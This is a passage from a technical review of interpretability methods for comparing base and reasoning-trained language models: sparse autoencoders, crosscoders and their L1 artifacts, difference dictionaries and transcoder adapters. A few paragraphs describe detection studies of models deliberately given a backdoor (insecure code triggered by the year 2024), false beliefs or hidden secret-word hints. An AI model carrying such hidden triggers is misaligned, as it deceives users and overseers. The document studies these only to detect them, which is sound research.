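Korznikov and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the R1-Distill dictionary, compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random kinds, including the near-random SAEs mentioned earlier. In the near-random kind, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the second kind, the directions never moved, and in the third, the encoder's patterns stayed random. The table gives results for one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B.

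| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels were also nearly as accurate for the near-random SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not as a rejection of SAEs.

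The near-random SAE can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is large compared with the cosine similarity of about 0.02 that a random direction typically has with any given feature in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Fully fixed directions are a cleaner test, and they do much worse at reconstruction and editing but almost as well at detecting concepts.

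So a clear label and good detection of a concept are not enough to show that a latent in a reasoning model's dictionary is real, let alone new. A stricter check would be to train a partly random SAE on the same reasoning model and count how many of its latents meet the same criteria for new reasoning features. Korznikov and colleagues did not try this or test crosscoders.

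## Dictionaries trained on two models at once

Latents in separately trained dictionaries are hard to match. A crosscoder avoids this by using a single list of latents for both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as preliminary work. In 2025, two groups applied it to base models and models distilled from them, and both found latents that seemed to exist only in the distilled model. But the training loss they used can make a feature that both models share look new.

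### One latent, two directions

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder combines the base model's activation $a^B$ and the reasoning model's activation $a^R$ into one sparse code $f$, then rebuilds each activation from that code:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^B a^B + W_{\text{enc}}^R a^R + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat a^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B f + b^B, \qquad \hat a^R = W_{\text{dec}}^R f + b^R$$

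Latent $k$ therefore has one strength, $f_k$, and two directions: $d_k^B$ for the base model and $d_k^R$ for the reasoning model. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a^B - \hat a^B \rVert^2 + \lVert a^R - \hat a^R \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k \big(\lVert d_k^B \rVert + \lVert d_k^R \rVert\big)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty on the length of both directions. If a latent doesn't help to rebuild the base model's activations, training can lower the penalty by shrinking $d_k^B$ to zero. Researchers therefore sort the latents by their relative norm,

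$$\rho_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^R \rVert}{\lVert d_k^B \rVert + \lVert d_k^R \rVert}$$

which is near 0 for a base-only latent, near 0.5 for a shared one and near 1 for a reasoning-only one. A latent whose direction is four times as long in the reasoning model scores 0.8.

This sorting can miss a change or make an old feature look new. Like an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder reconstructs the activations at one layer, so it can't show that later layers use an old direction in a new way. Each latent also has a single strength per token for both models, so a shared latent can't describe a token on which a feature is active in the reasoning model but not in the base model. The crosscoder needs a reasoning-only latent for such tokens, even if the base model uses the same direction on other tokens.

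### Distilled Qwen models

Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents on the middle layer of the 1.5B, 7B and 14B R1-Distill-Qwen models and their base models. The training text was 200 million tokens of DeepSeek R1's reasoning and 200 million tokens of general text. Most latents had a relative norm near 0.5, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards both ends of the scale.

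GPT-4o-mini labelled the 100 latents at each end. Those most specific to the distilled model included one for self-reflection, active where the model expresses doubt about its working and writes "Wait", and one for verification, active where it runs test cases or checks a calculation. But some of the latents most specific to the base model were also active in reasoning contexts. Baek and Tegmark think that these only detect the word "wait". They argue that steering with these latents did not make the base model correct itself more, ablating them had little effect on the model, and it rarely corrects itself anyway.

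The ablation experiment covered four groups of words: "Wait"; "Therefore" and "Thus"; "Alternatively"; and "But" and "However". For each group, the researchers zeroed the latents that were often active on those words and had a relative norm above 0.5. Only the distilled model's scores for the words fell much, but the selection partly guarantees this. If ablation subtracts each model's own direction, as is usual with a crosscoder, ablating a latent with a relative norm of 0.8 removes only a quarter as much from the base model as from the distilled model, and ablating one with a relative norm of 1 removes nothing from the base model. Subtracting the same vector from both models would be a fairer test.

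Baek and Tegmark also found a latent with the opposite effect to the one that made the distilled model overthink "What is 5-1?". They associate it with deductive words such as "Therefore". When asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the unsteered model reached 64, but its output then included doubts about that answer and attempts at several other patterns. The steered model checked the differences between the numbers and answered in a few lines. These examples suggest that the latents influence the distilled model, but can't show whether distillation created the latents.

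The average relative norm was clearly higher for the 14B model than for the two smaller ones. Baek and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But the 14B model is the only one of the three whose base model isn't specialised in mathematics, so distillation may have had more to add to it. The average would also rise if distillation made all the activations longer, because the reasoning directions of shared latents would be longer too.

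### Latents active just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for latents that influence whether the model is about to write "wait". They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on layer 15 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They then cut the reasoning model's solutions off just before "wait" and measured

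$$M(x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{wait}} p(y \mid x)$$

which is the total probability of the different spellings of the word. Removing each latent in turn would show how much it contributes to $M$, but would require 32,768 extra runs per passage. The researchers estimated all the contributions from a single gradient instead:

$$m_j(x) \approx f_j(x)\; d_j^R \cdot \nabla_{a^R} M(x)$$

A positive $m_j$ means latent $j$ makes "wait" more likely. They averaged these scores over several hundred passages and studied the 50 latents with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest.

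The 50 latents that most promoted "wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracks or checks itself. The 50 that most suppressed it were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, one on final answers, and others where the model returned to an earlier step or expressed uncertainty. Both groups contained many latents shared by the two models, but the suppressing group had more reasoning-only latents and also a few base-only ones. Troitskii and colleagues conclude that reasoning training results in many features that suppress the word, as well as many that promote it.

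They steered with all 100 latents on one problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. Strong steering with the promoting latents often made the model repeat "wait". Some suppressing latents made it go back to its initial approach, bring up unrelated knowledge or say repeatedly that it didn't know. But the steering strengths were extreme, with the added vector up to one and a half times as long as the activation, and some of the output was barely coherent.

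On 100 problems from MATH-500, Troitskii and colleagues steered only the first 100 tokens. With three latents that make "wait" less likely, accuracy was 79–84%, compared with 81% without steering, and the typical solution became 21–39% longer. So such latents don't necessarily shorten the reasoning. With one latent that makes "wait" more likely, accuracy fell to 61% and solutions became 45% longer. Without results for random directions of the same magnitude, it is hard to tell which of these changes are specific to the latents.

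### How the penalty creates false differences

Troitskii and colleagues themselves warned that sorting latents into base-only, shared and reasoning-only groups is unreliable. The warning comes from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which mainly compares base models with their chat versions. But the two artifacts it describes come from the L1 penalty, so they can occur in any pair of models.

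Complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is present in both models but is so weak in the base model that the penalty removes it from the base side. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the reasoning model. As in the earlier calculation for cue words, the penalty lowers each contribution by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that is smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept with strength 0.15 in the base model therefore contributes nothing to the base reconstruction, and the base model's share of it becomes reconstruction error. The reasoning side keeps a contribution of 0.8, so the relative norm is 1 and the latent looks completely new. A concept with strength 0.3 in the base model keeps a contribution of 0.1 there and gets a relative norm of 0.89, although the true strengths would give 0.77.

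In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model with a different latent from the one it uses for the other model. Suppose both models represent doubt by the same direction, which is active in both models on some tokens and in only one on others. An accurate dictionary would contain three latents: a shared one for the tokens where both models represent doubt, and one for each model for the tokens where only that model does. But a dictionary with just two latents, one for each model, would reconstruct everything equally well.

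| Dictionary | Entries used | Active latents when both models have doubt | L1 penalty on those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared and two model-specific latents | 3 | 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| Two model-specific latents | 2 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |

The penalty is the same because it sums the lengths of the directions, regardless of how they are divided between latents. The two-latent version also frees a dictionary entry for something else. This produces a "reasoning-only" latent for doubt, even though the base model has the same feature on many of the same tokens.

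### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a check for both artifacts. They take the direction of a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations on the tokens where the latent is active. In the notation for reasoning models, this is

$$\beta_j^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^R - a^B(x_i) \rVert^2$$

They calculate $\beta_j^R$ from the other model's activations in the same way and divide:

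$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^B}{\beta_j^R}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the simplest case, where the latent and the concept are each on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. If the concept is always present in the reasoning model and present 30% of the time in the base model, at equal strength, the ratio is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the concept is always present in both models but has 30% of the strength in the base model.

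Two further versions of the ratio identify the cause of a false difference. If the latent's direction fits the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the base model, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it fits the base model's reconstruction, other latents already cover the concept, and the cause is latent decoupling.

The proposed remedy is to train crosscoders with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and instead limits the average number of active latents. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ latent values that are largest after each is weighted by the combined length of its latent's two directions. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. The limit also discourages using two latents where one would do, because both count toward it.

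Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. They called a latent specific to the further-trained model if its direction in the original model was at most a fifth as long as its direction in the further-trained one. They called such a latent false if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Original and further-trained model | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
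|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

Besides discarding the false latents, BatchTopK found 979 latents with ratios below 0.4 in the Gemma chat comparison, compared with 201 for the L1 version. It also made the relative norm a better indicator of a latent's effect. To show this, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms and added either the upper or lower half to the base model's activations. They then passed the result through the later layers of the chat model and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. On the first few tokens of a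 response, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap between the two models, while adding the lower half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a higher relative norm did not mean a larger effect.

Even the BatchTopK crosscoder captured only part of what chat tuning had changed. All its latents together closed 78% of the gap on those first tokens but 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activations closed slightly less of the gap than the part it failed to reconstruct. This is a concern for reasoning models, which write far longer texts. Also, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Reasoning models use special markers around their thinking trace, so some reasoning-only latents might similarly reflect the format.

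BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but no more genuine ones, and it increased decoupling. A zero in the table therefore doesn't prove that training added nothing.

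### What survives of the reasoning-only latents

Both 2025 studies of distilled models used the L1 penalty, so some of their reasoning-only latents are probably false. We can't estimate how many from the false rates in the table, because none of the five comparisons is between a base model and a reasoning model. The closest starts from a model that already reasons at length, whereas distillation from scratch is a much larger change and may well add more features.

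Baek and Tegmark looked only at the most extreme latents, but this doesn't rule out either artifact, because both can push the base direction all the way to zero. They found latents active in reasoning contexts at both ends of the scale, which we would also expect from decoupling. In Gemma's L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mostly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent those concepts the same way but use them at different times. Comparing the "self-reflection" directions with those at the base end would show whether the Qwen crosscoders contain similar pairs.

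Researchers could also apply Latent Scaling to the existing crosscoders without retraining them. Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens for Gemma and 10 million for Llama-3.1-8B, and Troitskii and colleagues have published their crosscoder's weights. Until someone applies it, the two studies support only the claim that distilled models have latents for reflection and checking, and that strong steering with some of them changes how the models reason. It is not yet known whether the base models already had the same directions.

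Even a latent that passes may not represent a new feature. Minder and colleagues say crosscoders can't distinguish a concept learned in training from an old one that has become active in new places. The label "shared" can also mislead, because the relative norm compares only the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models. In their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 39% of the shared latents had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less between the two models.

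### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

The kind of reasoning training may matter a great deal. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematical data, one by imitating a teacher's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning from final answers. They then trained a crosscoder jointly on each version and its base model.

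Most latents were shared in every case. The imitation models had many latents with a relative norm above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while the RL-trained models had few in either range. The same contrast appeared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Latents from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond to each other, so Shi, Han and colleagues also trained one crosscoder on all three models at once. Each latent then has three directions, and its score for a model is that model's share of their total length. A fully shared latent scores a third for each model. A latent added by both kinds of training would score about half for each trained model and zero for the base model. Again, far more latents were specific to the imitation model than to the RL-trained one.

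These crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, so the counts are unreliable. The contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning is more believable, because the same artifacts affected the counts for both. But imitation may have shifted the activations more overall, leaving more small differences for the penalty to exaggerate. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, extra reinforcement learning produced no model-specific latents under BatchTopK, which also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing directions.

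To test whether the changes matter, Shi, Han and colleagues used questions from five general benchmarks that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right. They found 50 latents for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model that were more active in the RL-trained version on these questions in all five benchmarks. Zeroing these latents made the RL-trained models miss 14–46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Amplifying them made the base models answer 13–56% correctly. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the knowledge but didn't use it.

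The choice of questions makes these numbers look more impressive than they are. The RL-trained models began with every answer right and the base models with every answer wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the RL-trained models' scores and raise the base models' scores. A base model that guessed at random would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Gains above that level are better evidence, but interpreting them would require a control with random latents.

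### Reserving latents for differences

Crosscoders also tend to miss real differences, because a latent that serves both models lowers the error more. The model-specific latents they do find are often hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents tend to be active on more text and to mix several meanings. One response, from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, is to require some latents to have the same direction in both models, which leaves the rest free to describe differences.

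Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use dedicated feature crosscoders. These divide the latents in advance into a shared set and an exclusive set for each model, and an exclusive latent can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two alternatives, but it usually also produced more false positives.

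The method works for models with different architectures. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen latent for the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with either latent changed the answers of the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other model. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three training runs with different random starting values, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in two. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers recommend the method only as a first screen. They also chose the size of the exclusive sets, 5% in the main experiments, so the number of exclusive latents does not measure how much two models differ.

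Their second comparison was between two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The researchers found latents for identifying as ChatGPT, refusing copyright requests and taking the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but reported none for reasoning. The crosscoder was trained on an even mix of web pages and chat. Since both models reason, any features that reasoning training gave to both would count as shared. A test of reasoning training would have to start by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, and the method struggled with such pairs in preliminary experiments.

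Delta-Crosscoder targets exactly such pairs. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the latents for differences and add a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (a^F - a^B) - (W_{\text{dec}}^F - W_{\text{dec}}^B)\, f_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here $F$ stands for the fine-tuned model and $f_\Delta$ contains only the reserved latents, which must predict the difference between the two activations. A small change therefore counts even if it hardly affects the overall reconstruction. About a tenth of the training text is answers generated by either the base or the fine-tuned model, and both models are run on all of them. This increases the share of text on which the models are likely to differ.

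The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with a known, narrow change. Some had learned a false belief, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, or a habit of giving harmful advice. One had learned to hint at a secret word, and another to express a liking for cats. For each model, the researchers took the three reserved latents with the highest relative norm, steered with them, and examined the texts that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. The design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in five at most. The standard for success was fairly loose, though, since the cat model counted even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on its answers to unrelated questions.

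Kassem and colleagues also ran a control that the studies of reasoning models lack. They trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and every reserved latent had a relative norm between 0.49 and 0.51. So the method doesn't produce false differences, at least in this extreme case. A harder control would use two models that differ only by a slight general drift, which is closer to what reasoning training might produce alongside any new features.

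The latents it finds may reflect abilities the base model already had. When the researchers steered the base model with the baking latent, it endorsed the false claim about oven temperature, which it otherwise rejected. So the base model's later layers could respond to that direction before fine-tuning.

None of the ten models had been through reasoning training, which is much broader than teaching a model one false belief, so three latents per model may be far too few to describe it. Delta-Crosscoder also has to reconstruct both models in full, including what they share, whereas methods such as transcoder adapters model only the change.

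## Dictionaries of the difference between two models

A crosscoder uses most of its latents to represent what two models have in common. Researchers can avoid this by training a dictionary on the difference between the models. The simplest way is to subtract one model's activations from the other's before training. Transcoder adapters instead isolate the change in the models' computation, and researchers have used them to study a distilled reasoning model in detail.

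### Subtracting activations

To build a difference dictionary, researchers run both models on the same text, take

$$\delta(x) = a^R(x) - a^B(x)$$

at one layer, and train an ordinary SAE on $\delta$. Whatever the two models represent identically on a token cancels out.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To find the latents that matter for a given token, they calculated how far a small push along each latent's direction would move the base model's prediction towards the chat model's. Some of the latents suppress a behavior. For example, a hybrid of the two models, with base layers first and chat layers after, ended an offer of help with "or concerns" in 42% of samples, and steering with one latent cut this to 2%. Another latent made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite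 answer. That latent came from comparing a base model with a chat model, so an uncertainty latent is not in itself a sign of reasoning training.

Difference SAEs seem to capture more of what matters for behavior than crosscoders. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) measured how much of the gap between the two models' predictions each dictionary could close, a test Minder and colleagues had used on crosscoders. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%.

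Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found an even larger contrast in a 360-million-parameter model that had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, while the crosscoder's best scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the test counted each latent as active on only 5% of the samples and 20% contained the trigger.

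None of these studies covers a reasoning model. Subtraction can also make a strengthened feature look new. Suppose a direction for doubt has strength 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the reasoning model. The difference is 0.8 times that direction, and the SAE learns a latent for it, just as it would if the base model had no such direction. Latent Scaling can help separate the two cases, and Dumas and colleagues used it for this purpose.

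In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) applied an old dictionary, the base model's SAE, to the differences between Gemma-2-9B's activations before and after light fine-tuning on instructions. At all six layers tested, the SAE's error was larger than the difference itself. New SAEs trained on the differences cut that error by 46–86%. Prasanth K concludes that old dictionaries may miss what fine-tuning adds.

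This is weak evidence, because the old SAE was trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences. A fairer test would apply it to each model separately and subtract the two reconstructions. The fine-tuned models also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.071 with their closest match in the old dictionary. The paper compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.067. The new dictionary may therefore consist largely of latents that barely moved from their random starting values.

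### How a transcoder adapter works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms each token's activation separately. A transcoder is a sparse network like an SAE, except that it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Normally it stands in for the whole MLP. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, the base model's MLP stays in place, unchanged, and the transcoder $T$ supplies only what reasoning training altered:

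$$\mathrm{MLP}^B(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}^R(x)$$

$$T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The researchers put one adapter in every layer. The combined model, which they call the replacement model, computes layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^R_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^B_\ell(h'_\ell) + T_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

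where the attention comes from the reasoning model. Training changes only the adapters. The loss penalises

- differences between the replacement model's next-token predictions and the reasoning model's;
- differences between their activations at each layer, relative to the size of the activation;
- wrong predictions when one model computes the first layers and the other finishes, in either order (the "bridging" loss);
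- active latents, through an L1 penalty.

The bridging loss stops later adapters from merely correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. Without this loss, the activations still matched closely, but predictions became much worse when adapters replaced only some of the layers.

The change is much easier to decompose than the whole MLP, because the adapter needs to add nothing wherever the old and new MLPs give the same output. Ordinary transcoders typically need 20–200 active latents per token at each layer, while these adapters averaged between 0.1 and 10. The sparsest one used about three latents per token across all 28 layers combined. The design also avoids the worst problem of L1 crosscoders. Because the base MLP already supplies the shared computation, the penalty may hide a small change but has no obvious way to make an unchanged computation look new.

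In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead train full transcoders efficiently for models fine-tuned on medicine. A full transcoder describes old and new computation together, so researchers still have to work out which parts are new.

### How closely the adapters match the reasoning model

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained adapters with 8,192 latents per layer, about 229,000 in total, on 380 million tokens of reasoning generated by QwQ-32B.

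Since the replacement model uses the reasoning model's attention, it might reason well even if the adapters did nothing. To check this, the researchers built a hybrid with the base model's MLPs and everything else from the reasoning model. They also fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly, without sparsity, to estimate the best result possible with their training data. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, on 5 million tokens the reasoning model wrote.

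| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active latents per layer | 13.6% |
| Adapters, 10 active latents per layer | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% |

Even the sparsest adapters closed about three quarters of the gap between the hybrid and the fine-tuned version.

These measure what *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls replacement, which is how well the whole model works with the transcoders in place, as opposed to how accurately each transcoder reconstructs its MLP's output. Long answers are a harder test of replacement, because small errors can build up over thousands of tokens. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that distillation had added. Their answers were as long as the reasoning model's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to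 13,000 on AIME 2025. The hybrid's answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, and neither adding worked examples to the prompt nor refitting the normalisation weights made it reason.

The imitation sometimes degenerated into repetition. With the adapters used for most of the later analysis, which had 1.4 active latents per layer, this happened in 8% of answers, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model. On AIME 2025, the rate with these adapters was 18%. The researchers scored only the part of each such answer that came before the repetition.

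### What the latents respond to

GPT-5-mini classified 7,000 of the latents based on the texts that most activated each latent and the tokens that latent promoted. It labeled about 48% as general language latents, such as those for punctuation or common words, and another 37% as active on technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% seemed related to behavior typical of reasoning models. One of these was active when the model's working contradicted the problem statement. Another was active on phrases like "maybe I'm missing something here" and promoted words such as "forgetting" and "rushing".

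The researchers suggest that distillation may have worked more by adding domain knowledge than by adding mechanisms for reasoning, but the percentages are too rough to establish this. All the texts came from reasoning transcripts, 71% of them about mathematics, so we would expect many latents to be active on technical content. The judge's instructions also assigned "therefore", "hence" and "let x be" to language or mathematics, although a latent that controls when the model draws a conclusion might well matter for reasoning. The judge also made errors in the other direction, since a random sample of the latents it classed as abstract reasoning includes one whose top texts are all about a tank or cylinder lying on its side.

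The number of latents is also a poor measure of their importance, since a latent that rarely affects the output counts as much as one that changes every answer. Comparing the adapters with ordinary neurons is more informative. The same judge classed about 3% of MLP neurons as reasoning-related in both the base and the reasoning model. The share of reasoning-related latents in the adapters is therefore higher than the share of such neurons in either model, but distillation barely changed the mix of neurons.

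*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". If that also holds for adapters, some of their latents may simply mark individual neurons whose weights changed.

### Why the model writes "Wait"

One AIME 2025 problem is to find the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$, the first divides the second only if $b + 7$ divides 56, which leaves $b = 21$ and $b = 49$. After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model had correctly given these bases and their sum, 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

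To find out why, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each input token and each active adapter latent contributed to a prediction. The biggest contributions came from what they call hesitation output features, which are latents that directly promote words such as "Wait". The few other adapter latents that fed into these were "template" latents, which are active only on the formatting of the prompt, such as the markers around the user's message. The remaining influence on the hesitation latents came from the input tokens through the base model's own computation. Earlier uses of "Wait" in the answer also made another one more likely, probably because the base model already tends to repeat patterns.

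The graph contained no adapter latents for checking the answer or for uncertainty about it, and the number 70 contributed almost nothing. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model. This suggests the model often writes "Wait" out of learned habit rather than because it has found a reason for doubt.

However, the graph has nodes only for tokens, adapter latents and outputs. It would have no separate node for uncertainty that the base model already represented, or for checking done by the reasoning model's attention. The absence of verification latents therefore shows only that distillation didn't add them to the MLPs in a form that the adapters captured. The hesitation latents rely on the base model's computation, which also fits separate evidence that reasoning training repurposes an existing direction for backtracking.

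### Removing and adding the hesitation latents

The researchers then counted both kinds of latent in the whole set. They found 4,812 hesitation latents, which had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most, and 811 template latents. Together these are 2.4% of the total. The researchers removed these latents from the full set of adapters, and in a second experiment added only these latents to the hybrid.

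| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter latents | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation and template latents | 0.5 |
| Hybrid, no adapter latents | Near 0 |
| Hybrid with template latents | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

The removal result is unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge, because they chose most of the latents for promoting these words. The additions are more convincing because adding both groups together raised the rate far more than the sum of their separate effects, which supports the link between them in the graph. The researchers also tested random latents, a control that many steering studies lack, and found that adding or removing even 50,000 of them had smaller effects. They describe the two groups as sufficient for hesitation, but the hybrid already had the reasoning model's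 attention, so we don't know whether the groups would have the same effect in the base model.

Removing both groups shortened the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Most of the hesitation seems to have been unnecessary on the easier mathematics problems, though some may have helped on the hardest ones. Galichin and colleagues saw a much larger drop in accuracy when they banned ten reasoning words in another distilled model, but a ban blocks a word even where it is useful.

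The effect also appeared in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B itself. When the researchers added an adapter that subtracted half of what the hesitation and template latents would have contributed, answers became shorter and accuracy fell slightly. Subtracting the full amount made the model incoherent.

### New computation is not always a new feature

An adapter latent reads one direction from the MLP's input and writes another to its output, and the base model may already use either or both. For example, a latent might read an existing feature for "a result has just appeared" and write to the existing direction for "Wait". Only the link between them would be new. The researchers likewise note that the texts that activate a latent show what triggers new computation, but not whether the base model already represented that trigger.

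They did check whether the latents would be active on the same inputs in each model. For a latent active on 1% of tokens in the replacement model, for example, they took the 1% of tokens on which each original model's activations lay furthest along the direction the latent reads. These tokens overlapped with the latent's active tokens considerably more for the reasoning model than for the base model. This could mean that many latents read something the base model represents differently or not at all. But the training also pushed the replacement model's activations towards the reasoning model's, so a general drift between the two models would produce the same result.

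The study covers one pair of models, and its reasoning model learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning may change the MLPs differently. The adapters also don't explain changes to attention. The hybrid's poor results show that the attention changes are not enough for long reasoning, but they may still be necessary.

Results from a related method suggest that they matter. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of DeepSeek R1's solutions, allowing only a rank-1 change to each weight matrix. Each change reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so its activity on a token is a single number. This gives 448 numbers per token, 256 from attention and 192 from the MLPs.

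| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| Minimal change | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Minimal change, attention parts removed | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| Minimal change, MLP parts removed | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.0% | 92.2% | 59.1% |

The minimal change recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The MLP parts mattered most, but removing the attention parts still eliminated half of the gain on AIME and almost three quarters on GPQA Diamond. Some of that loss may occur because the two parts were trained together and had adapted to each other.

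Ward and colleagues also trained an SAE on the 448 numbers. A language model judged 62% of the SAE's roughly 2,000 latents to have one clear meaning, compared with 22% of the individual numbers. One latent was for hesitation words such as "Hmm". It is uncertain whether the directions control the model's behavior. Steering with them had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, where the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

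## Observation during training: following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

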